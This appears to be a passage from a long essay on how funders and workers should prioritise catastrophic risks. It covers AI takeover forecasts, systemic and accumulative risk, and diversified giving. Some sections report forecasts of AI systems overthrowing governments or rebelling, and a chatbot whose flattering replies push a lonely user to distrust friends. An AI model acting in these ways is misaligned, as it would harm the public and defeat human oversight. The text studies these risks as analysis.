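His main reason for urgency is that AI may soon take over the work of improving AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than had been made in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

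He had other evidence. In one test made up of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, the share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent in a year. Infobae reports that in two months Christiano had raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from a half to about two-thirds, based on data in which he had low confidence. Three researchers from the evaluation group METR had spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but much of their evidence remains secret.

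The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarised Paul Christiano as giving a one in three chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). This is a forecast of what AI could do, not of how likely a takeover is.

One risk's lead over another can grow much larger if it is expected sooner. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years put the risk from AI at only three times that from engineered pandemics. If his 1 in 30 for pandemics were spread evenly over the century, the risk over the next three years would be about 0.1 per cent. Christiano's September figure for an AI takeover in that period was 150 times larger. That would exceed the hundredfold gap at which 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident in a ranking, if the two problems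 were equally tractable and neglected.

The comparison is rough because it combines two people's guesses about differently defined events, and because AI may itself make a pandemic more likely in those three years. But it shows how someone could accept Ord's view of pandemics and still conclude that work on them can wait. That conclusion depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If it took another thirty years, most of the extra lead would disappear.

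Mowshowitz, who also takes the danger very seriously, thought many people had changed their forecasts too much after METR's report. In *AI #194* he advised readers to prepare both for the world to go crazy in 2027 and for a 2029 that still looks mostly normal. Someone who leaves a field because of a one-year deadline should have some plan for the second case.

Even a short deadline does not make every switch worthwhile. Rodriguez cites a calculation by Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving in which a person who needs three months to learn the field and find a job has only nine months of a year left for useful work, and each further month of delay removes more than a tenth of that time. By the same calculation, someone who needs a year to retrain would contribute nothing before the deadline.

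### Who has moved, and how far

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016 while still researching many other problems. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would do little to no research on careers unrelated to AI. It recognised that this would leave other areas more neglected and called the decision a bet that might not pay off. It still did not think everyone trying to do the most good with their career should work on AI.

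The organisation focused most narrowly on AI where other work would displace AI work. Staff who write an article about an unrelated problem can't spend that time writing about AI, so the organisation sharply raised the bar for such articles. Adding an unrelated vacancy to the job board takes little away from finding AI jobs, so it kept listing unrelated vacancies, though it raised the bar for these too. It also kept biosecurity in scope where it overlapped with AI.

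By late 2026 its public output had narrowed a great deal. All twelve posts that 80,000 Hours published in its newsletter between 24 September and 30 November were about AI. Yet in January 2026 it had pushed its AGI forecast back. It changed "AGI by 2030" on the page announcing the shift to "AGI within the next decade", explaining that it now considered 2030 to 2035 more likely than any time before 2030. Ten months later, Rodriguez's appeal described a much shorter window.

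Other organisations have moved less. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement without directing it. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (November 2026), he said that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety. He added that global health and development had for many years received much more money than AI. Attention and money can therefore give quite different impressions of how far a movement has shifted.

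Despite its new spending on AI safety, Coefficient Giving has also tried to adapt its global health work. In a call for proposals, its programme officer Deena Mousa seeks projects that would improve people's health and incomes in a world transformed by AI. The funder keeps working on global health but changes which projects it supports, which is a practical alternative to waiting until AI's effects are clearer.

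### Putting AI first without worrying only about misalignment

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI could transform the world within a decade or so. They expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research and produces perhaps a century of technological progress in less than ten years. But they think this would raise many problems besides misalignment, including dictators who use AI to seize power, new weapons, the treatment of AI systems that may have feelings, and rules for claiming resources in space.

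They call a development a grand challenge if decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent of the difference in value between immediate extinction and a near-ideal civilisation. This category is broader than existential risk, since it includes a lasting loss of 1 per cent of all resources to a totalitarian regime.

Their answer to "aligned AI will solve it" depends on timing. They agree that much of the work on nanotechnology can wait, because the technology will probably come late in the intelligence explosion and AI can help with it. But other problems may arrive before AI can help. Seizing power with AI should be easier for people who already have some power than for AI systems acting alone, so a human takeover could come first. If it did, a superintelligence that obeyed the new rulers would not help remove them.

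Some chances to act also disappear early. Countries may settle major new rules for outer space by around 2027, and the last comparable treaty has lasted for nearly 60 years. While rival powers don't know who will win, they have a reason to agree to share the benefits of AI, because a country might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it. Once a country has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

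MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that solving one of these problems in isolation can make another worse. Merging all advanced AI development into one project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would give whoever ran the project enormous power. Legal rights for AI systems might give them less reason to rebel, but might also rule out some methods of aligning them. Someone who cared only about misalignment could get both decisions wrong.

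This is a strong argument against ignoring every risk except misalignment, but a weaker one against concentrating on misalignment. A grand challenge that only just meets the 0.1 per cent threshold could matter a hundred times less than a 10 per cent chance of losing nearly everything to an AI takeover. People who think a takeover is very likely can accept the whole list and still put almost all their effort into preventing one. The list also does little to justify work unrelated to AI, since it consists of problems that an intelligence explosion would create or speed up.

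### What exclusive focus needs to be true

To give AI priority, a funder or worker needs to believe only that their next dollar or year would do more good on AI than anywhere else. That can be true even if AI takes decades to spread, hospitals keep all their value, and work on pandemics also makes the AI transition safer.

Working only on AI requires much stronger assumptions. Nearly all the benefits of other work would have to arrive too late or be wiped out by AI, and hardly any of that work would have to be able to make the transition go better. AI work would also have to remain the best option after many more people and much more money went into it, since the claim is about where all the effort should go. A short deadline can justify focusing on AI temporarily and returning later to problems that can wait. Those problems would still matter, and some, like malaria, would kill people in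 the meantime.

"AI matters a hundred times more" and "nothing else matters" may have the same practical implications for a talented engineer who could work on either problem. They have different implications for a biologist like ScienceMon, who works on lung disease and lacks the skills for AI safety. The biologist should carry on if AI work merely outweighs lung research, but has little reason to do so if lung research is close to worthless.

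## The case that catastrophic risks cannot be separated

A funder who ranks four risks and a campaigner who works on only one of them both treat the risks as separate, which some researchers think is a mistake. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) suggests that humanity faces a single global catastrophic risk, to which nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and a warming climate all contribute.

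Systemic risk arises from links between parts of a system that let failures spread or combine. In March 2021, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The loss was large because many businesses depended on that one route.

Many of the researchers who take this view have worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Some would accept a ranking that accounted for the links between risks, while others doubt that it makes sense to ask which risk is biggest.

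### What a list of hazards leaves out

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in whatever the hazard hits, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as a city's position on a fault line. A strong earthquake in an empty desert is a hazard, but it poses little risk because almost nothing is exposed to it.

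Liu and colleagues use the formula to organise ideas rather than to calculate, but invented numbers show how it works. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century that a dangerous engineered virus escapes, a 50 per cent chance that an escaped virus spreads worldwide, and a 2 per cent chance that a worldwide outbreak destroys civilisation for good. The existential risk is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent.

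Halving any of these numbers halves the risk, so if larger food reserves halved the 2 per cent, they would do as much good as halving the chance of an escape. They would also help after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption. Someone who thinks only about hazards will try to prevent the escape instead. In a table with one row per hazard, the foundation's staff would have to split the value of the reserves among several rows, and could easily leave it out of all of them.

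Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they come about. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. People leave others in place by doing nothing, for example by not building a defence against asteroids. Others are by-products of things people have built, such as centralised power grids that a solar storm could knock out. Governments keep some on purpose, such as nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, which may deter an enemy but make an accidental war more likely. Laws can do a lot about grids and missiles, though not much about the need for air.

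The "boring apocalypses" in the title of Liu and colleagues' paper are slow collapses, in which a fairly ordinary shock destroys a society that has been weakening for years. They worry that governments could prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, believe the danger had passed, and then see their societies destroyed by social strife or ecological collapse a few decades later. They accept that the usual approach of studying the hazard itself is right for a few hazards. If a physics experiment destroyed the planet, for example, no food reserve would help, so only the hazard would be worth studying.

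In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) think it is naive to ask whether climate change is an existential risk, as if the answer depended on whether its direct effects could kill everyone. They would instead ask how much, and by what routes, climate change adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world at the time.

They also argue that looking for one hazard that could kill everyone favours speculative dangers such as AI, because nobody can yet rule out the scenarios in which AI does this, whereas plenty of data constrains the scenarios for climate change. This is a fair warning about how people choose priorities, but it doesn't show that the risk from AI is small. A danger can be both large and hard to study, and the evidence about AI has grown a great deal since 2021.

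Arnscheidt and colleagues add two more ideas to hazard and vulnerability. Amplification happens when a system turns a shock into something much larger than its direct impact. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. For example, people have already burned most of the fossil fuel that is easy to reach. This depletion does little harm while modern mines and oil rigs are working, but after a collapse the survivors might not have enough easily accessible energy to industrialise again. They could find metal more easily than their ancestors did, though, by scavenging it from ruined cities.

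### Why the links may be getting more dangerous

Arnscheidt and colleagues imagine 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them together, each ladder is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. International trade has a similar effect. A country with a bad harvest can buy grain abroad, which prevents many local famines. But the world now depends on a few staple crops and a few large exporters, so a failure among those exporters could cause hunger in many countries.

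Manheim suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse will almost certainly come eventually.

The argument begins with a simple model. If a system needs all of its N parts, and each part fails independently with probability F, then

chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

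If each part of a system has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, and the system fails when any part does, then a system with ten parts has about a 10 per cent chance of failing and one with a hundred has about a 63 per cent chance. An old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, while a modern one may need satellites, computer chips, remote servers and the companies that supply them.

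Backups can solve most of this problem if they are independent. If each of the hundred parts has a spare that also fails 1 per cent of the time, the system's chance of failure drops from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. Carmakers thought they had this protection because they bought metallic paint from several suppliers. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a pigment factory, they discovered that all the suppliers got their pigment from it. Later research on several industries found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same companies further up the chain.

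Manheim expects firms to spend too little on preventing such failures, because a firm can lose no more than everything it has, even if its failure costs the rest of the economy far more. Moderate spending on reliability could even make the eventual disaster worse. If failures are rare, people keep adding new systems on top of old ones, throw away the older equipment and forget how to use it, so they can't go back to it when a serious failure comes.

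Manheim lists developments that would refute the hypothesis. New technology might make critical systems sturdier as well as more efficient. Society might become rich enough to afford backups for everything, or engineers might learn to foresee nearly all failures and prepare for each one. Computer networks are already robust because their designers planned for parts to fail.

Manheim's modern examples, such as a shortage of car paint, all ended in recovery. They show that hidden common weaknesses exist, but the idea that such weaknesses could end civilisation is still a conjecture.

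### How one risk affects another

Risks can be connected in four main ways, which cause different amounts of trouble for someone trying to rank them.

One crisis can trigger another. In a nuclear war, burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere. The soot would block sunlight, harvests would fail, and people would starve in countries that had taken no part in the war. Human reactions can extend the chain. When food prices jump, some governments ban exports to protect their own people, which usually pushes prices up further elsewhere. An analyst can account for these chains fairly well in a ranking by adding the later deaths to the estimate for the crisis that started them.

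A single condition can also raise several risks at once. Suppose a government fears that a rival is getting ahead. It enlarges its nuclear arsenal, urges its AI companies to move faster and refuses to let inspectors into its biological laboratories. A list organized by type of catastrophe would show three separate problems, even though the same rivalry caused them all.

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that many hazards have this kind of common origin, because competition rewards people for creating them and weak institutions fail to stop them. The people responsible may be few. 78 companies and state producers account for more than 70 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions to date, nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead in AI. An analyst can include rivalry in a ranking, as Ord did with great-power war, but must then estimate its effect on every risk it raises.

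Shocks that arrive together can exceed a society's capacity to respond. A country with six months of spare grain could survive a drought that left it four months short, or a pandemic that closed its ports and caused the same shortfall. If both happened in the same year, it would be eight months short and would go without food for two months.

This case is the hardest to fit into a list of separate risks. An analyst who studied only the drought or only the pandemic would predict no famine. There is also no good answer to which one caused the famine, since preventing either would have prevented it.

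How much such cases matter depends on how often shocks coincide. If the drought and the pandemic are independent and each happens in one year out of 100, they will coincide about once in 10,000 years. If a drought makes the pandemic ten times as likely, they will coincide about once in 1,000 years. Ord argued in *The Precipice* that a single catastrophe is more likely than two at once, which is usually true of independent events but may not be of linked ones.

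Finally, measures against one risk can worsen another. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which a government might introduce to catch anyone trying to engineer a pandemic. A dictator could use the same system to find and crush opponents. It might also reveal where a rival state hides its nuclear weapons, and that state could then fear losing them in a surprise attack and be tempted to use them first. A biosecurity team that counted only the pandemics prevented would overstate the value of the surveillance.

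Computer security provides a real example on a smaller scale. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects computers from attack. The update crashed millions of Windows machines, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. The damage spread widely because so many organisations relied on the same protection.

### The double catastrophe

In 2013 Seth Baum and colleagues described a chain that combines several of these links, which they called a "double catastrophe". It involves a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere. The chain has five steps:

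1. Greenhouse gases keep building up, and governments start spraying to hold temperatures down.
2. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft have to keep replacing them.
3. A war, a pandemic or some other disaster causes a collapse, and the flights stop.
4. The warming that the particles had been hiding returns quickly. Climate researchers call this a termination shock.
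5. The survivors of the collapse have to cope with a rapidly changing climate when they have the least food, money and organisation.

Suppose the particles had been offsetting 1.5 degrees of warming. Without them, the world might warm by most of that amount in a decade or two rather than over much of a century. Farmers could adapt to the slower warming by breeding new crops or moving, but would have much more trouble adapting to the faster warming, especially without working seed companies and ports.

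Cremer and Kemp use the same case to criticise studying hazards one at a time. The spraying alone doesn't look like a global catastrophic threat, and its danger depends on how governments run it, how much warming it hides and what else goes wrong. Arnscheidt and colleagues treat it as a standard example of latent risk, because the danger exists from the day spraying begins but does no harm unless spraying stops.

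The chain could break at several points. A short pause would do little harm, so the collapse would have to ground the aircraft for a long time. Several countries might own suitable aircraft, and any one of them could resume the flights. If the first disaster were a nuclear war, soot would cool the planet just as the particles' cooling effect faded. The returning warmth might make the nuclear winter slightly milder, at least until the soot cleared, so two disasters together are not always worse than the sum of their separate effects.

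Even so, governments that decide to spray should guard against this chain by continuing to cut emissions, so that the particles never hide much warming, and by keeping spare equipment in several places.

### Disasters that build up slowly

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar argument about risks from AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over time, until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

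Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind of risk with an imagined world in 2040 that has several problems, none of which threatens humanity's survival by itself. AI-generated fakes have made people distrust almost everything they read. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and ordinary household devices are easy to hack.

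In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, and people riot. Officials try to restore order, but much of the public doesn't believe them. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Decisive and accumulative risks call for different precautions. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls on the most advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies to monitor different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for weaknesses that could bring down several banks. A regulator who considered only whether each accumulative harm could end civilisation by itself would dismiss all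 of them.

One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread fast, but the world recovered from it. The 2040 story describes in detail how things might fall apart but explains much less about why nobody could ever rebuild them. Without that explanation, it describes a global catastrophe rather than an existential one.

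*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) applied the idea to the everyday use of chatbots. Each post in a social media feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole gives someone a very narrow view of the world. Similarly, a chatbot might give a lonely person a hundred individually harmless replies that together encourage them to distrust their friends. Companies that test one answer at a time would miss this, a problem the paper calls "trajectory neglect".

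The cited evidence is mixed. One study found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online expressed more of it later. In another, three weeks of talking to a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. But a four-week randomised trial found no significant effects from the types of chatbot and conversation it assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, though the heavier use may not have been the cause.

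These harms affect individual users and are far smaller than the collapse in Kasirzadeh's story. Li and colleagues argue only that a harm shouldn't be taken less seriously because it is hard to see, not that accumulative risks are as severe as existential ones. Their paper supports testing AI products over months of use, but they say little about whether many small harms could add up to an existential catastrophe.

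### Objections to the systemic view

Critics often say that claims about systemic risk are hard to test. Historians can nearly always find links between a disaster's causes afterward, and a theory that allows small causes to have large effects, and large causes to have small ones, fits almost anything that might happen next. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that nobody can know the full state of the global system. They also note that the proposed warning signs of tipping points, where a small change sets off a large one, have so far explained past shifts better than they have predicted new ones.

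Kasirzadeh replies to this complaint that the accumulative model's complexity is an advantage, because people who use the model will watch how harms combine and look for critical thresholds. But she doesn't say where those thresholds are, and hopes that computer simulations will help find them. Until someone can say what level of distrust or unemployment is dangerous, people monitoring these harms won't know when to issue a warning.

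A better reply is that simple rankings are hard to test too. Cremer and Kemp point out that nobody knows how to check the accuracy of Ord's estimates. Parts of the systemic view are easier to check than an estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe this century. Researchers can map which suppliers depend on the same factory, or measure whether outages now spread further than they did ten years ago. Such studies can show whether the system is becoming more fragile, though not how likely a global collapse is.

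Another objection is that most links between risks may be weak. Almost anything can affect almost anything else, but most shocks fade. The world absorbed the Suez blockage, the 2008 financial crisis and a pandemic, and the same trade links that spread trouble also brought vaccines and spare parts. If most links change a risk by only a few per cent, an analyst can ignore them without changing the ranking.

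The record of recovery is some comfort, but today's degree of global connection is recent and has rarely been tested by a very large shock. The number of air passengers doubled between 2000 and 2019. The links between risks also vary greatly in strength. Anders Sandberg, one of Arnscheidt's co-authors, has described a network of risks with a densely connected core, a less connected region around it and an edge where hazards are nearly independent. An asteroid strike belongs near the edge, so it makes sense to estimate its probability separately. War, food supply and political breakdown probably belong in the core. Nobody yet knows how much of the total danger lies there, and people on both sides mostly guess from their general picture of the world.

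For a funder, the most damaging objection to the systemic view is that it gives no guidance on what to do first. Knowing that everything is connected doesn't help the foundation's staff decide where to send its $100 million. The view's defenders concede much of this. Manheim offers no way to compare the importance of different failures. Liu and colleagues admit that the added complexity makes it harder to design a response, and leave open whether the trade-off is worth it. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend looking for leverage points, where a small intervention has a large effect, but describe finding them as a priority for future research.

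Ord has said he prefers to start with a simple model and add complexity only where it is clearly needed to fix a glaring fault. He is happy to wait until people who favour complex models point to important results.

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson's work on how island nations would cope with disasters suggests one possible leverage point. New Zealand produces plenty of food, but it moves that food by road and has closed its only oil refinery. In any disaster that stopped fuel imports, people could go hungry while food sat on farms. Someone studying nuclear war or pandemics separately might not have noticed this. Leverage points can also be specific to one risk. Arnscheidt and colleagues mention access to computing power, which governments could use to control the development of advanced AI.

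Examples like these answer part of the objection by showing that studying the system can reveal useful projects that a list of hazards would miss. They don't show whether reopening a refinery would do more good than building a vaccine factory. To decide that, the staff would still have to estimate what each project achieves across all the risks it affects and compare the results, which is a form of ranking. Some people avoid the comparison by favouring broad interventions, which improve the handling of many risks, but those interventions also compete with one another for money.

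Others have responded to the uncertainty by asking the field to support several approaches. In May 2023 researchers met at a workshop held by the Cambridge centre and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eighteen people, including Maas, Beard and Sandberg, signed a statement calling for pluralism in the field's methods, definitions and moral views. They argued that the evidence about existential risk is too thin to prove any single approach right, so researchers should spread their efforts across several and learn from their disagreements. They also wanted to give more people a say in which work gets funded.

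The signatories accepted that this would cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities. Critics replied that nearly everyone already favours some kinds of diversity and rejects others, and that the statement gave no criteria for telling them apart. A foundation would need such criteria, because it can't fund every approach that somebody considers neglected.

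## The case for spreading effort across risks and defences

A foundation can rank AI above every other risk and still give part of its money to work on pandemics. People who favour spreading effort accept the ranking but deny that the top risk should get everything. They argue that each extra dollar spent on one problem tends to achieve less than the one before, that people disagree about values, that a funder learns more by working on several problems, and that some defences work against many risks.

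### Diminishing returns

Suppose a foundation can fund two routes to a safer world. If it puts n units of effort into the better route, the good it does is

0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

and the same effort on the other route does

0.3 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

Both gains rise quickly at first and then level off, at 0.6 and 0.3. The foundation's total is the sum of the two.

The first unit does twice as much good on the better route as on the other. Each further unit there does a little less, and after about 14 units the next one does no more good than the first unit on the other route. A foundation with only 10 units should therefore put them all into the better route. A foundation with 100 units should put the first 14 there and divide the remaining 86 equally, for a split of about 57 to 43.

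| Units available | All on the better route | Even split | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.236 | 0.199 | 0.236 (10 and 0) |
| 30 | 0.466 | 0.475 | 0.499 (22 and 8) |
| 100 | 0.596 | 0.826 | 0.830 (57 and 43) |

An even split loses about a sixth of the possible good with 10 units but almost nothing with 100. Concentrating 100 units loses more than a quarter.

So Landsburg's advice that small donors give everything to one charity is compatible with a large foundation spreading its money. But the right charity depends on what others have already funded. If they have put 20 units into the higher-ranked route and none into the lower-ranked one, a small donor should give everything to the lower-ranked one.

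Diminishing returns give much less reason to fund options that are far behind. If the better route were a hundred times as good as the other, the foundation should spend 92 units on it before giving the other anything. With a budget of 100 units, it would give the weaker route four.

### Dividing researchers between methods

The same curve appears in a model of how scientists should divide their work. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models out of toy parts. They all agree that X-rays are more promising, so they all use them. But only model-building can reveal this structure, so they never find it.

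In Kitcher's model, the gains are chances of success. If N researchers are available, the best number to put on the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

where p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly they respond to effort. With 100 chemists, chances of 0.6 and 0.3, and a k of 1/20, the answer is again 57. That division gives an 83 per cent chance of finding the structure, compared with 60 per cent if all 100 use X-rays. Some split is best whenever kN is larger than ln p₁ − ln p₂, so the case for splitting gets stronger as the community grows or the two methods' chances get closer.

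Kitcher argued that people can each choose sensibly and still do badly as a group. His example was continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists went on developing the theory. Kitcher thought geology was better off for their stubbornness, even if the evidence at the time was against them. Similarly, a researcher could accept that AI is the biggest risk and still choose to work on pandemics because so many colleagues already work on AI.

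Selfish motives can produce a similar division. If the chemists want a prize, and everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, some will leave the crowded method for the less promising one. With the numbers above, they would settle at 72 and 28, which gives an 81 per cent chance of success. This happens only if they know roughly how promising each method is and how many rivals are using it. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's model for depending on such idealisations. According to a summary of their project, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how the model behaves. Their criticism is a reason to doubt that ambition will divide a field well without planning, but it doesn't affect how the best split is calculated.

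Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where the first few researchers achieve little and progress speeds up once enough have joined. If each method needs 50 people to reach its full potential, dividing 100 chemists equally between the methods gives a 90 per cent chance of success. If each needs all 100, an even split gives only 45 per cent, and putting everyone on the better method gives 60 per cent. A funder who spreads money too thinly could leave every field below its critical mass.

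### Disagreement about values

The best-known policy of spreading money comes from Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defined a worldview in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These may be beliefs about facts, morality or how to reason under uncertainty. Worldview diversification means putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

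Karnofsky began with the case against the policy. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against caging hens could spare over 200 hens for each dollar, which Karnofsky roughly converted to one year of hen life for each cent. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it matters a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much good, and if it doesn't matter at all, they do none. Only a narrow range of values for a hen's year would make the two options about equal. One of them is probably far better, so a funder who doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing might back its best guess.

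He replied that any of several worldviews might turn out, after more careful thought, to be the best guide, so he treated their expected value as roughly similar. He also thought returns diminished steeply. For causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, he guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good.

Suppose a budget can be split among ten worldviews, and a tenth of it would do 5 units of good if spent on the best worldview and 1 unit if spent on any other. An even split would do 5 + 9 = 14 units. Spending the whole budget on the best worldview would only double its 5 units to 10. But if the best were more than nine times as good as each of the others, this would do more good than an even split. Karnofsky accepted that the argument for spreading fails when one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better. The argument therefore depends heavily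 on his judgement that the worldviews are roughly similar in value, which he found difficult to model formally.

Karnofsky had another argument for cases where no common measure of good exists. Before they know which of them will be rich, people with different values might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the others will fund everyone's most important causes until returns diminish sharply. If his guess about returns is right, the rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, while the others would gain far more.

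Nobody has made such an agreement, and a funder who is confident in its values may not feel bound by it. The argument is also little help in deciding how to divide money between AI and pandemics if everyone's goal is to prevent extinction. People who share that goal but disagree about the probabilities can average their estimates. Values matter more in the choice between preventing extinction and preventing disasters that humanity would survive, because people disagree about how much future generations count.

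Karnofsky didn't recommend worldview diversification to small donors, among whom he included people giving $100,000 a year.

### Learning and keeping options open

A funder that works on several causes can change its priorities more quickly, because it takes years to hire people who know a field and to help that field grow. In 2016, Karnofsky thought it very possible that a worldview other than the one he then favoured would look much stronger in ten years.

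The history of Open Philanthropy's AI funding supports his argument. It began supporting AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists took the subject seriously. Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he at first doubted that the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. As AI kept improving, the funder increased its giving for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Some of the groups ready to use the money existed because of its earlier grants. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that later became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100.

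This history supports keeping a small presence in several fields more than it supports dividing the whole budget among them, because $250,000 was a tiny part of what the funder gave away. Someone who ranked AI first in 2015 could object that much more funding at the time would have left the field stronger today.

Spreading effort also helps a funder test its judgement. Suppose it thinks each of ten causes has a 20 per cent chance of a major success. If it's right and the causes are independent, backing all ten gives an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, so ten failures would suggest its estimates were too optimistic. If it backs only one, it has an 80 per cent chance of failing even if its estimate is right, so failure would teach it little. Karnofsky made this argument without the numbers, but he thought the benefit was limited because ten causes is still a small number and the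 same people would choose them by similar reasoning.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money now

Coefficient Giving, which directed more than $1 billion in 2025, has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, according to Berger. Staff move money towards the fund where the next dollar would do the most good, until it would do about as much good in any of them. The same reasoning produces the 57 to 43 split.

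According to its *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving generally divides money between worldviews by how credible it finds each one overall, rather than by equalising returns, because it doubts that one scale can measure them all. It accepts that it will therefore fail to maximise its impact by any single standard. If a credible worldview ran short of good projects, equalising returns would move money elsewhere, but a rule based only on credibility would not.

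Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports commitments of $168 million for AI safety in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably over $1 billion in 2026. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026. The funder also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, part of what *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes as a one-off surge from its main donors.

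In 2016, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a field like AI risk over the next decade or so. Coefficient Giving now commits at least ten times that much and considers staff time the main limit on its impact. The level of funding at which returns fall sharply can change as a field grows, so a funder shouldn't rely on an old estimate of it.

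Coefficient Giving also spreads its money within AI safety because it has no single theory of how to make AI go well. One team plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the others hedge across a range of possible arrival dates.

It favours having many independent funders in global health too, partly so that the field can cope if one changes course, as the MacArthur Foundation did when it stopped funding work on nuclear risk.

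### Defences that serve many risks

The philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguished targeted attempts to shape the future from broad ones. A telescope that searches for asteroids is targeted at one danger, while better emergency planning is broad, because it could help after an asteroid strike, a pandemic or a cyberattack.

The value of breadth depends on how much of the total risk comes from one source. Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the total risk at 1 in 6. On those figures, a broad measure that reduced every risk by 1 per cent would do as much good as a targeted measure that reduced AI risk by about 1.7 per cent. A targeted measure that reduced AI risk by 5 per cent for the same money would be the better choice. Broad measures look better to people who think the total is divided more evenly, or that much of it comes from dangers nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can design a targeted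 defence against an unknown danger, just as nobody could have designed one against nuclear weapons in 1930.

In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) compare humanity to a tightrope walker. Because many things could make the walker fall, they think it is more useful to provide a balancing pole than to work out which gust of wind is most dangerous. The pole represents collective intelligence, the ability of groups to combine what their members know.

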